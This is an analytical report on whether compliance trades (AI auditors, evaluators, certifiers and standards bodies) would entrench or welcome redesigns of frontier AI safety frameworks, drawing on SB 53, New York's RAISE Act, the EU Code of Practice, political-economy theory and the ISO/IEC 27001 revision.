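# Do Auditors, Certifiers and Standards Bodies Entrench AI Safety Frameworks?

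## What AI safety frameworks require and who is paid to check them

A safety framework is a document in which a developer of advanced AI models states which severe risks it tests its models for, which test results require it to add safeguards, and who in the company decides. AI companies began publishing them voluntarily in 2023. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that make them compulsory for the largest developers, and the European Union has written a code of practice around them. Several trades now earn money from compliance with these laws and with the much larger body of AI rules for ordinary businesses. They audit, test, certify, advise, sell software or write the standards that the others apply.

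The laws are new and may turn out to be badly designed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that AI changes so quickly that legislators who act early risk "entrenching ineffective policies", while waiting leaves the public exposed. Entrenchment means that a rule survives, whatever its merits, because changing it would now hurt people who have power over it. The trades that do the checking might be among those people. A group is a constituency for a rule if its income or standing depends on the rule and it can act to defend it, as farmers are for farm subsidies.

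The important question is how such a group would respond to a redesign, meaning the replacement of a rule's basic design. A legislature would be redesigning the rules if it replaced company-written frameworks with government licences, but only revising them if it moved a threshold or added a risk to the list. OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

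### What a framework contains

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by the end of 2025. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows that most follow one basic design, which laws later copied.

The company starts by naming a few ways AI could lead to catastrophe. The most common are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. For each, it sets a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do for the danger to become serious. For example, a model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it could give meaningful help to a novice with basic relevant training who wants to create a known biological threat. The company then tests its models against the threshold. It is supposed to try hard to draw out everything a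 model can do, since a less thorough test would make the model look safer than it is.

A model that reaches the threshold triggers safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Others limit what users can get a released model to do. If the safeguards are not ready, many frameworks commit the company to hold back the release or to stop development. The remaining clauses, on governance, cover who signs off, what outside oversight there is, and how the company will update the document.

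The frameworks vary more than this outline suggests. All twelve have safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine, conditions for halting development in eight, and a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities in seven. The companies also rewrite their frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023 to the current version 3.4, and the revision of February 2026 dropped the company's central promise to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. The wording of a company's voluntary policy is therefore unlikely to be hard to change, though the laws may be.

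### From company policy into law

Lawmakers adopted the template with few changes. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding state bills failed, while the modest ones, which mirror what companies already do, passed. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and none of the newer state bills CSIS examined included that requirement.

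California's successor law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies in full to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. They must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists ten matters the framework has to cover, including thresholds, safeguards, the security of weights and the use of third parties. The legislators based the list on existing practice, and their findings describe such frameworks as something the major developers had "already voluntarily established". According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for what developers disclose. A developer has to explain how it manages catastrophic risk (roughly, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident),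 but it sets its own thresholds.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments of March 2026 brought it close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the act has the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's and that the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. Unlike California's law, the act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so the department could add detail to the template without a new statute.

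The EU's version is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (European Commission, 2025) calls for the familiar parts: risk tiers, safeguards for each tier, an allocation of responsibility, and a reassessment at least every twelve months once a model is on the market. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the underlying obligations with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to a Wilson Sonsini note to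 clients (2026).

CSIS doubts that either Europe or America exported this design to the other. The same few companies, academics and campaign groups took part on both sides of the Atlantic, and the rules developed together. Yoshua Bengio, the deep-learning researcher, backed SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. Ziosi was a vice-chair on the Code's safety chapter before helping to write the Carnegie guide to California's law. The laws, which company practice had shaped, then informed a template for companies. METR (2025) put this fill-in-the-blanks safety framework into the public domain in August of that year, drawing first on the EU Code and second on existing company policies. The METR (2025) revision from November added elements from SB 53.

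*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by Gallagher for the watchdog group The Midas Project, reported that Anthropic did not submit its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply with SB 53. Instead, the company wrote a second, thinner document with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. Gallagher argued that an auditor who checked Anthropic against this document would probably pass the company, because Anthropic had designed the document to be easy to satisfy. That is a critic's reading of the company's motive, but under SB 53 an outside checker can compare a company's conduct with what the company wrote, which may be very little. People who want a redesign often start from this problem.

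### The trades and what they sell

Assurance is the general term for services that give others reason to trust a claim about an AI system or its maker. The kinds of organizations that provide it, or help companies prepare for it, sell different services.

Evaluators sell tests of the model itself. METR and Apollo Research are two of the better known, though METR is not quite selling its tests. It describes pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it access to models and tokens (credits for running them). Auditors look at the company as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public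 information.

That paper also shows that AI auditing is at an early stage. It defines four assurance levels for audits, places the best current practice at the lowest, and judges the top two not yet feasible. It recommends an accreditation programme for auditors and audit requirements in government purchasing. Its authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, the product-testing company UL Solutions and AVERI, an institute that works on verifying AI developers' claims and includes the lead author, Miles Brundage. Some of the people who would do the auditing are therefore helping to shape demand for it. However, many of the other authors are academics with no such stake, and the paper calls for new payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, which auditors seeking to protect their fees would be unlikely to propose.

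Certifiers issue written statements that an organisation or product meets a published standard. Consultancies and law firms sell advice, and they also publish free client bulletins, such as those explaining the RAISE Act, presumably to attract paid work. Software vendors sell governance, risk and compliance (GRC) software, which turns a rule into a list of controls and collects evidence that a company has met each one. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) bring together committees, largely of industry experts, to write the standards that certifiers check against, and many of these bodies sell copies.

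The EU's toy rules show how standards, certification and accreditation fit together. European law sets general requirements, such as that a toy must not choke a small child. Details, such as how hard a tester should pull on a teddy bear's eye, are in a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a toymaker who follows it gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat the toy as lawful on the points the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The toymaker may use another method but must then prove that it is good enough, which is usually slower and more expensive. If the toymaker pays a laboratory to examine the bear and state in writing that it meets the standard, the laboratory is providing certification. In accreditation, a national body examines the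 laboratory and formally recognises it as competent to certify.

Each organization in this chain spends money before it earns any. The laboratory buys equipment, trains staff and pays for its own accreditation. If the rule then changes so that the old tests no longer count, the laboratory may not recover all of this money, which gives it a reason to prefer the old rule.

Safety frameworks do not yet have a chain like this. The EU Code is not a harmonised standard, and under its own terms, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. California and New York let developers decide whether to use outside evaluators, while Illinois requires outside assessment. The Code calls for external evaluation, but CSIS notes exceptions where a model resembles one already considered safe or where the developer cannot find suitable experts. A chain could still form, because SB 53 requires each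 developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards, and signatories to the Code may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same ground. A standards committee could therefore fill in much of the template without a vote by any legislature.

### Ordinary companies and frontier developers

Most of the trades just described have other customers. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples of uses that the EU classes as high-risk, including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Banks, schools and employers of every size do these things. The duties for such systems will apply from December 2027, after a postponement, and from August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).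 Many companies also want a general system for managing their use of AI. The usual reference is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard with which outside bodies can certify compliance. This work is enterprise AI management, and its typical questions are whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly and whether anybody in the company is responsible for it.

The frontier template applies to far fewer companies. The Commission describes its safety chapter as relevant only to a "small number of providers". Using May 2026 estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above California's computing threshold, all from OpenAI or xAI, and about fifteen more above the EU's lower threshold. The California count must be too low, since Anthropic would have had little reason to write a compliance document for a law that did not cover it. But even after a generous correction, the template covers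 only a handful of firms, while many thousands use software to screen job applicants or score borrowers. Most spending on AI compliance probably comes from the second group.

Someone who has invested in complying with rules on business uses of AI has not necessarily invested in frontier safety frameworks. A consultant who has spent two years learning how banks should document credit-scoring systems would lose nothing if California replaced SB 53 with a licensing regime. An evaluator whose whole practice is testing models against biological-weapons thresholds would be affected immediately, although its skills might be just as useful to a licensing authority. The size of the whole AI compliance industry is therefore poor evidence of how many people would fight to keep frontier frameworks. Better evidence would be money or training that would lose its value if those frameworks were replaced,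 or a link, such as a shared standard or a large firm active in both markets, that gives enterprise compliance businesses a reason to care about them.

There are three views on how these trades would respond to a proposed redesign. The first is that they keep existing rules in place, because people who have paid to learn, certify or automate a rule will defend it. The second is that they profit from change, since every new rule brings new clients who need help with it, so they have little reason to resist a redesign and some reason to welcome one. The third is that they are too weak for their preferences to matter much, and that developers and governments will decide.

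## The case that compliance trades hold existing rules in place

The argument that compliance trades defend existing rules combines several older ideas from economics and political science. A new rule creates demand for specialised help, and firms invest in providing it. Redesigning the rule would make part of that investment worthless, so these firms have a reason to oppose it. They are few and each has a lot at stake, so they can organise more easily than the many people who would each gain a little from a better rule. Some also sit on the committees where officials and experts work out the details. As more firms invest each year, a redesign becomes more expensive and gains more opponents.

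Most of the evidence behind this argument comes from pensions, trucking and employment law, so it may not carry over to AI.

### How a rule creates its own supporters

E. E. Schattschneider, a political scientist who studied American tariffs, wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics". Political scientists call this effect policy feedback, and Paul Pierson reviewed the later research on it in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993). Interest groups often form after a law passes because the law creates benefits, which Pierson calls "spoils", that recipients want to keep or enlarge. For example, American Civil War veterans organised after Congress made their pensions more generous, and then demanded further increases.

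A law that requires outside assessment of AI developers, as Illinois's does, could have the same effect on assessors. Under such a law, developers have to buy an assessment from somebody, so assessors no longer have to persuade them that it is worth buying. Officials may come to depend on the assessors too. Pierson notes that governments often need information and skilled people that private groups control, which gives those groups influence over policy. If only a few evaluators know how to test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, legislators will probably ask those evaluators how to define the test.

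But laws also create opponents. When Congress passed regulatory statutes that applied across many industries in the early 1970s, American companies responded by forming or reviving general business lobbies such as the Business Roundtable. A rule that gives auditors an income may likewise provoke opposition from the companies that pay them. Pierson also conceded that nobody knew how common policy feedback was. Scholars had collected persuasive examples of it, but they had not counted the laws that produced no organised supporters. And an assessor who needs some rule to exist doesn't necessarily need the current one, since a replacement might bring just as much work.

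### What a supplier would lose

A supplier's stake in a particular rule depends largely on asset specificity, which the economist Oliver Williamson used to explain why companies make some things themselves and buy others. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), he explained that an asset is specific if its owner cannot move it to another use or customer without losing some of its productive value. A delivery van is hardly specific, while a mould that stamps door panels for one model of car is very specific. Knowledge can also be specific, and it often becomes more so as people learn the peculiarities of one job by doing it.

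Suppose an audit firm spends $1 million on training and accreditation for one set of AI rules, and then makes $300,000 a year from them. If the legislature replaces the rules and the same staff can make $270,000 a year under the new ones, the firm loses $30,000 a year and probably won't oppose the change much. If they could make only $50,000, the firm loses $250,000 a year and has a good reason to hire a lobbyist.

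The original $1 million is the same in both cases. Economists usually treat money already spent as irrelevant to present choices, which is why Pierson, in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), called "sunk costs" an unfortunate term for what ties people to a policy. People are tied to it because their old investment still produces income, and they would have to invest again to earn as much under a different rule. So a large training bill is weak evidence of a motive to resist unless one also knows what the training would be worth under the new rule.

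Williamson himself raised the best objection to this step. He pointed out in a footnote that specificity is a design choice, since a supplier can make its product less specialised if it accepts somewhat worse performance. An evaluator who expects the law to change can write test software that works on any model and hire people with general knowledge of biology and machine learning. Anthropic has revised its safety framework so often that an evaluator would have been unwise to tailor everything to one version.

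*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) advises AI auditors to concentrate on one or two subfields. Whether this makes them more dependent on existing rules depends on the subfield. Someone who tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks could do that work under almost any law, but someone who specialises in the ten matters that SB 53 requires a framework to cover could not. The paper also uses salaries to measure how specialised an auditor's skills are, and rates cybersecurity auditing for nuclear plants as medium because an analyst earns about $122,000. Salary is a poor guide to dependence on existing rules, because an analyst may be paid well for skills that many employers want, in which case a new rule would do her little harm.

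The entrenchment argument also extends Williamson's theory beyond its original subject, which was how businesses protect specialised investments through long contracts or by merging with their customers. He cites a count of over 800 empirical tests by 2006, most of them favourable, but these were tests of how people organise transactions. It is plausible that an auditor would protect its investment by lobbying for an old law, but those tests don't establish it.

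### Why a few suppliers can outweigh many beneficiaries

A motive to resist change matters little if nobody acts on it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest often do nothing about it, because each would benefit whether or not they helped. The exceptions are small groups and groups that can force their members to take part or reward them for doing so.

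Suppose a redesign of AI audit rules would be worth 50 cents a year to each of a state's 40 million residents and would cost each of ten audit firms $1 million a year. The residents would gain $20 million a year and the firms would lose $10 million, so the redesign would be worth making. But few residents would read a bill or write to a legislator for 50 cents, while each firm could sensibly spend several hundred thousand dollars to stop the redesign.

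George Stigler applied this reasoning to regulation in 1971. As Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, he treated regulation as a product that industries seek from government, and argued that they usually prefer barriers to entry over subsidies, because newcomers would share the subsidies. An accreditation requirement is such a barrier. Accredited auditors would benefit from keeping competitors out, and they would lose their head start if a redesign made everyone apply again.

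The audit firms still face Olson's problem among themselves, since each would like the others to pay for the lobbyist. Olson's answer, which Econlib describes as his "by-product theory", is that an organisation can sell its members something they want for themselves and lobby with the profits. A professional association could do this by selling exams and training to AI auditors, without asking them to donate to a cause.

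The auditors might also find allies among the companies they audit. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's view that costly safety rules can favour big companies, which can afford them more easily. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010, for instance, led many smaller banks to leave the market. A large AI developer that already has a compliance department could therefore prefer the existing rules to simpler ones that would help its rivals. This effect is probably weak for SB 53, because the law largely exempts the smallest developers.

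Deregulation in the United States counts against the strong version of Stigler's theory. He expected industries to want limits on entry and to keep them, but within about a decade of his article the country had deregulated airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas. His own evidence was also thin. He found that states had tended to license larger occupations earlier and took this as a sign of those occupations' political strength, but he described the results as "not robust". Carrigan and Coglianese point out that states may instead have introduced licences where the public most needed them. Peltzman later proposed a milder theory, in which officials look for the mix of policies that wins them the most support across all the groups involved. Under that theory, auditors would get some of what they want, depending on which other groups also want to influence policy.

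This argument is harder to apply to AI because Olson's logic favours small groups with a lot at stake, and the developers of frontier models are a smaller and much richer group than the auditors. If the developers want a redesign that the auditors oppose, the auditors are likely to lose.

### Positions from which suppliers can shape or block change

Audit firms may not need much lobbying power if the rules already give them a role. Discussions of regulation usually cover two parties, a regulator and the company it regulates. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, in *Enriching the RIT framework*, add the intermediaries between them, such as auditors and certifiers (RIT stands for regulator, intermediary and target). Intermediaries interpret the rule for companies, check whether they follow it, and tell the regulator how it is working, which gives them a say in how it develops. An audit firm can check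 documents more cheaply and consistently than it can inspect what people do, so it has a reason to recommend requirements that documents can satisfy. If the regulator keeps taking such advice, the rule will move towards the methods auditors already use, and a design that needs other methods will look less and less practical.

Blocking a change is also easier than making one. Supporters of a redesign have to win at every stage, while opponents may need only one committee to disagree or one vote to be delayed until the next session. Pierson argues that political institutions have a strong bias towards the status quo, partly because the people who create them want to bind their successors. Politicians' short time horizons add to this bias, since a redesign causes disruption immediately and its benefits may come after they have left office. In 1981, an adviser asked David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's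 budget director, to deal with the long-term financing of Social Security. Stockman declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. When officials think this way, auditors can block a redesign by making it only a little more troublesome.

How much this matters depends on who holds these positions and what they want. Abbott and colleagues emphasise that intermediaries have diverse goals and that it matters who selects them. Staff at a nonprofit who test models because they fear a catastrophe might support a stricter design even if it gave their work to someone else. Stein and colleagues note that commercial auditors whom the developer chooses and pays tend to be lenient so that the company will choose them again. For the same reason, these auditors may hesitate to oppose their clients over legislation, in which case their lobbying would reflect what developers want.

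Governments can also keep the most important positions for their own staff. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes and found that public bodies did more of the work where the potential harm, the uncertainty and the sensitivity of the information were high. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in developing the audits, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors. Stein and colleagues recommend that governments take a direct part in safety-critical tests of AI models, and a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees to do this.

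Moving the testing into government would remove the profit motive, but public employees have specialised skills too. When the Depression came, Britain had an administration that was good at paying unemployment benefits, and found it easier to expand those benefits than to start a public works programme. Sweden already had public works and built its new economic policy on them. Pierson (1993) cites this comparison, from research by Margaret Weir and Theda Skocpol, to show how earlier policies affect what governments can do later. A government laboratory with 300 people who test models against capability thresholds would presumably find it easiest to recommend more thresholds.

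### When compliance practice becomes the rule

Compliance trades can also fix the meaning of a rule without lobbying anyone. The sociologist Lauren Edelman described how this happens in American employment discrimination law in her book *Working Law* (2016). According to *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on the book, managers' ideas of compliance spread between organisations and eventually shape judges' decisions. The law forbids discrimination but leaves employers to work out how to prevent it, so they write policies and set up complaints procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommend the same measures to other employers. Judges then begin to treat these measures as evidence that an employer has obeyed the law, whether or not they have reduced discrimination.

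This is most likely to happen where a law is vague, its results are hard to measure, and many advisers explain it to companies. AI safety laws fit this description. SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds, and a year without a catastrophe is very little evidence that a framework works. If regulators and judges come to regard a certain set of documents and tests as what a responsible developer does, companies may go on doing the same things even after a legislature rewrites the statute. The essay also qualifies Edelman's theory by noting that managers' reworking of a law does not always make it less effective. A vague duty to manage catastrophic risk may have no effect until someone turns it into a test that an engineer can run.

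Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often cannot judge the quality of an organisation's work directly, so they examine the system by which the organisation controls its own quality. The organisation responds by producing records that show the system exists, and the effort spent on what auditors can check may displace the work that the checks were for. In AI, an auditor can easily confirm that a developer's safety committee met four times and kept minutes, but it's much harder to find out whether the committee would have stopped the release of a dangerous model. Auditors whose business depends on checking such records would have a lot to lose if the law required an assessment of the committee's willingness to block a release.

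Power's argument applies less to evaluators, since they test the model itself. Meeting minutes also have some value because they give an outsider something to check, unlike an expert's unexplained opinion that a model is safe.

### Why honest experts might resist too

People in compliance trades can sincerely believe in the rules they help keep in place. Pierson draws on research in psychology and organisation theory to argue that people in complicated settings rely on "mental maps", which lead them to absorb information that fits their beliefs and filter out the rest. Businesses find out fairly quickly when customers stop buying. In politics it is much harder to connect a decision to its results, so mistaken beliefs can last a long time, especially when a whole group of specialists shares them. Beliefs about AI catastrophes should be even harder to correct, because a bad framework could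 operate for years without anything going wrong.

An evaluator who has spent five years refining capability thresholds will tend to see a failure as a reason for better thresholds. Colleagues who decide that thresholds are a mistake will probably find other work, so a legislative committee looking for expert witnesses will hear mostly from those who stayed, all of whom may sincerely believe what they say.

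Evaluators who oppose a redesign may also be right. People get better at a job with practice, and a redesign makes some of that experience less useful. If experienced evaluators say that a new system would make the tests worse for several years, either self-interest or knowledge of the work could explain their view.

### Why a redesign would become more expensive every year

The claim that change gets harder with time comes mainly from research on technology. The economist Brian Arthur identified four conditions under which an early lead reinforces itself: set-up costs are high, users improve with practice, the option becomes more useful as more people adopt it, and people choose the option they expect others to choose. Pierson applies these conditions to politics, and AI safety frameworks could meet all four. Evaluators pay once for equipment and training, then get faster. Insurers, customers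 and regulators learn to read the same kind of report. Consultants study whichever rules they expect to survive, which makes those rules more likely to survive.

Pierson illustrates such a process with an urn containing one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the share of red balls rises from 50 to 67 percent. Once the urn contains 1,000 balls, half of them red, drawing another red one raises the share by only about 0.05 percentage points. Chance in the early draws largely determines the final mix, which no one can predict beforehand. Safety frameworks are only a few years old, so on this account a redesign now would be far easier than one in 2040.

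Pensions are a real example. Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher both wanted to move retirement income towards private provision, and Thatcher got much further. Pierson attributes this partly to the age of the two systems. American workers had been paying for the previous generation's pensions since 1939, so a switch to private saving would have made one generation pay for both its parents' pensions and its own. Britain had no mature earnings-related scheme, so the problem was much smaller there.

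But Social Security was protected because millions of people had arranged their lives around it. Pierson suspected that effects on the general public would be the most important kind of policy feedback. A few thousand auditors cannot create a commitment on that scale. Governments can also order everyone to change at once, as Britain did when it adopted metric units, although Pierson points out that this switch was fairly cheap and the main difficulty was coordination.

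Even if redesign becomes more expensive, keeping the old rule may be sensible. Williamson proposed presuming that an existing arrangement is efficient unless someone can describe a feasible alternative that would be better after paying for the change. Critics can rebut the presumption by showing that the obstacles to change are unfair. Suppose a new audit system would bring benefits worth $100 million. If retraining everybody would cost $150 million, it makes sense to keep the old system. If retraining would cost $10 million, and the auditors who would bear all of that cost block the reform, the old system has become entrenched.

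### Four tests for the evidence

To show that a compliance trade entrenches a rule, one would need evidence on size, specificity, voice and outcome.

The size of a compliance trade is the number of people and the amount of income that depend on a particular rule, rather than on AI rules in general. It shows whether there is a trade at all.

The trade's assets are specific to a rule if they would lose value under a different design, so their specificity depends on which alternative is being considered. Evaluators' skills could be useful to a licensing authority but might lose nearly all their value if legislators relied on liability lawsuits instead. The best evidence of specificity is what happened to old skills and certificates when a rule actually changed.

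Voice means political action, such as submissions to consultations, lobbying and votes on committees. What the trade asks for matters as much as how hard it lobbies, because a group that wants more auditing may not care how the law defines an audit. Silence is difficult to interpret. Pierson warned that a policy can become so locked in that nobody bothers to fight over the alternatives, which leaves no conflict to observe. A trade's silence is therefore fairly good evidence against entrenchment if somebody has proposed a redesign, but we learn little from it if nobody has.

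The outcome test is whether the trade changed what legislators, regulators or standards committees decided. It is the hardest test to apply because auditors who oppose a reform may be on the same side as developers with far more money, and the reform might have failed without the auditors' opposition. The most informative cases are those in which auditors and the companies they audit wanted different outcomes, and decision-makers had to choose between them.

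## The case that compliance trades profit from change

Compliance trades can also profit when rules change. When a legislature or standards committee revises a rule, companies that followed the old version have to compare their current practices with the new requirements (consultants call this a gap analysis), retrain staff, update their records and often pay an auditor to check the result. If this work pays well, compliance trades should welcome frequent revisions that leave the need for their services intact, such as changes to AI safety rules every year or two.

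### Who makes this argument

Consultants sell help with regulatory change. Consulting Magazine's *The Regulatory Compliance Market* (2018) lists "regulatory change management" among the services companies look for. An opinion piece in DC Journal argues that each new rule adds complexity, that complexity raises the value of people who can interpret it, and that compliance has therefore become a growth industry. The piece cites an estimate that 1,100 American federal rules, completed over four years, imposed $1.8 trillion in compliance costs, but that figure doesn't show how much went to advisers.

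Recent experience in Europe suggests that even deregulation can create work for the compliance trades. Since February 2025 the European Commission has proposed about a dozen "omnibus" bills, which amend several laws at once to reduce the burden on business. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies told Politico this simplification was too slow, costly and complicated. Some of that cost presumably goes on consultants' fees. *The EU Digital Omnibus*, a guide to the bill on digital rules by the consultancy Bridewell, ends by offering to "identify simplification opportunities" for clients. Proposals can also create work before they become law. The International Bar Association's *Navigating the EU's Omnibus drive* quotes advice to in-house lawyers to monitor a food-safety proposal that was still "just an initiative".

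The Digital Omnibus is easy for advisers to like because it would mostly revise existing rules. The law firm CMS concludes in *The EU’s digital omnibus* that in data protection the "accountability spine remains intact". Clients would still need someone to explain their duties, and they would also need to know which ones had changed.

In *Kludgeocracy*, Teles (2012) described American policy as a pile of kludges, or clumsy patches, and blamed this partly on a "kludge industry" of consultants and contractors. He cited Christopher McKenna's history of management consulting, which found that consultants who advised governments regularly recommended giving consultants and contractors a greater role. These firms then had the money to lobby to keep programmes complicated. Teles added that legislators who control a committee often let a bill through only if it leaves their favourite programmes alone,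 so Congress adds new programmes on top of old ones. In AI, that could mean a licensing law on top of company-written safety frameworks, which would give the compliance trades two sets of rules to work on.

Haldane (2013) said much the same of finance in *Turning the red tape tide*, when he was the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability. The Glass-Steagall Act, America's main banking law after the crash of 1929, ran to 37 pages, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ran to 848. Haldane thought that regulators, lawyers and tax accountants had "large amounts of human capital invested in complexity" and would lose if governments simplified the rules. He wanted governments to start afresh, since removing one layer at a time would reopen old loopholes.

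Teles and Haldane expect these professions to welcome additions to the rules and resist removals. Neither measured how hard the professions lobby. Haldane gave their resistance only a few lines and attributed most of the rulebook's growth to crises, scandals and loopholes, which would have lengthened it even if every accountant had wanted it shorter.

### A simple model of what a firm gains or loses

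A firm's gain from a change equals its transition fees minus its retooling cost and the recurring margin it loses. Transition fees are what clients pay for extra work during the change, minus the staff costs of that work. Retooling includes new training, software and accreditation. Recurring margin is the profit on work that clients buy every year.

As an invented example, suppose a certifier has 100 clients and makes a margin of 5,000 a year on each. Each client is then worth 25,000 over five years, without discounting.

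| Change | Transition fees | Retooling cost | Margin lost over five years | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised standard; all 100 clients stay | 300,000 | 150,000 | 0 | +150,000 |
| New scheme; 70 clients stay | 420,000 | 400,000 | 750,000 | −730,000 |
| Government testing; 20 clients stay | 0 | 0 | 2,000,000 | −2,000,000 |

The new scheme brings in the most fees, but the certifier still does badly under it. Fees exceed retooling costs by only 20,000, a profit that losing one client would wipe out, and the certifier loses thirty clients. With government testing it spends nothing on retooling but loses far more. The same firm could therefore serve its own interest by lobbying for a revised standard one year and against government testing the next.

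A rule change is worse for a certifier whose tools and expertise are highly specialized for the old rule. Retooling costs more, and the certifier probably keeps fewer clients because competitors can learn the new rule just as quickly.

The table leaves out any new clients a redesign might bring in. If the new scheme were compulsory and gave the certifier 30 additional clients from the start, on the same terms as the old ones, its loss of 730,000 would become a gain of 20,000. A law that required every frontier developer to buy an outside assessment might have this effect, even if it discarded the current template. The certifier may still be wary, because it can only guess how many new clients it would win.

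Too much churn can also hurt the firms that profit from it. In the first row, each client pays 3,000 for the transition. If seven of the 100 clients decided the certificate was no longer worth the trouble and left at once, the certifier would lose 175,000 in margin, more than its whole profit from the revision. Certifiers therefore have a reason to want revisions every few years but not every few months.

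### What happened when ISO/IEC 27001 changed

Certifiers recently went through a large revision of ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security. ISO published a new edition on 25 October 2022 to replace the one from 2013. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which coordinates the bodies that accredit certifiers, gave companies until 31 October 2025 to switch (*Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27001:2022*, 2023). Every certificate for the old edition then became invalid, even if its printed expiry date was later.

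The changes were fairly small. The standard's list of controls, or security measures, shrank from 114 to 93. Eleven controls were new, 24 combined older ones and 58 were updates. A certified company had to do a gap analysis and revise its statement of applicability, the document that records which controls it has chosen and why. It also had to show its auditor that any new or changed controls it had chosen were working. IAF thought the impact on companies "need not be significant".

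Certifiers also had to do their own gap analyses, revise their procedures, train their auditors and satisfy their accreditors that they could audit the new edition. In its bulletin *Transition to ISO/IEC 27001:2022* (2022), the British accreditation body UKAS asked them to submit a documented gap analysis by 31 March 2023. An accreditor that assessed the change separately had to spend at least an extra half day on it.

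IAF required at least half a day of extra auditor time if the certifier checked the transition during a recertification audit, which companies undergo every three years, and at least a full day otherwise. In *Client Information “ISO/IEC 27001:2022”*, the German certifier TÜV NORD told clients that it would charge them for this time, plus an eighth of a day for each site sampled in a multi-site audit. *ISO 27001 certification costs*, a guide by the British consultancy IT Governance, puts an auditor's daily fee at about £1,250, so a company with one site would have paid roughly £625 to £1,250 extra. This was small compared with the cost of a first certification, which the guide estimates takes 22 days and costs £27,500 for a company with a little over 2,000 employees.

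ISO counted 71,549 valid ISO/IEC 27001 certificates in its 2022 survey. If all of them had moved to the new edition at the British daily rate, certifiers worldwide would have collected between £45 million and £90 million over three years. This very rough estimate ignores companies that dropped out, companies with many sites, and lower fees in other countries. Certifiers also had to pay their auditors out of this revenue.

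The deadline helped certifiers sell other things too. BSI, which is both the British standards body and a certifier, advised clients to buy copies of the new standard and its associated list of controls, and offered transition courses. LRQA's *Preparing for ISO 27001:2022 transition by October 2025* recommended booking an auditor early because demand would probably rise. A month before the deadline, SGS's *Last Chance to Transition to ISO/IEC 27001:2022* (2025) warned companies that they would need a full new audit if they missed it. These are advertisements, so they show what the certifiers hoped to sell.

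IAF also increased the minimum time for a separate transition audit. The first version of its *Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27001:2022* (2022) required half a day, and a second version six months later required a full day. The certifier Brand Compliance passed this change on to its clients in *Changes to transition requirements ISO 27001:2022*. The second version covered more changes than the first, including a new clause on how a company plans changes to its security system, which may explain the extra time. Neither version shows who asked for the increase, so it isn't clear evidence that the industry was giving itself more work.

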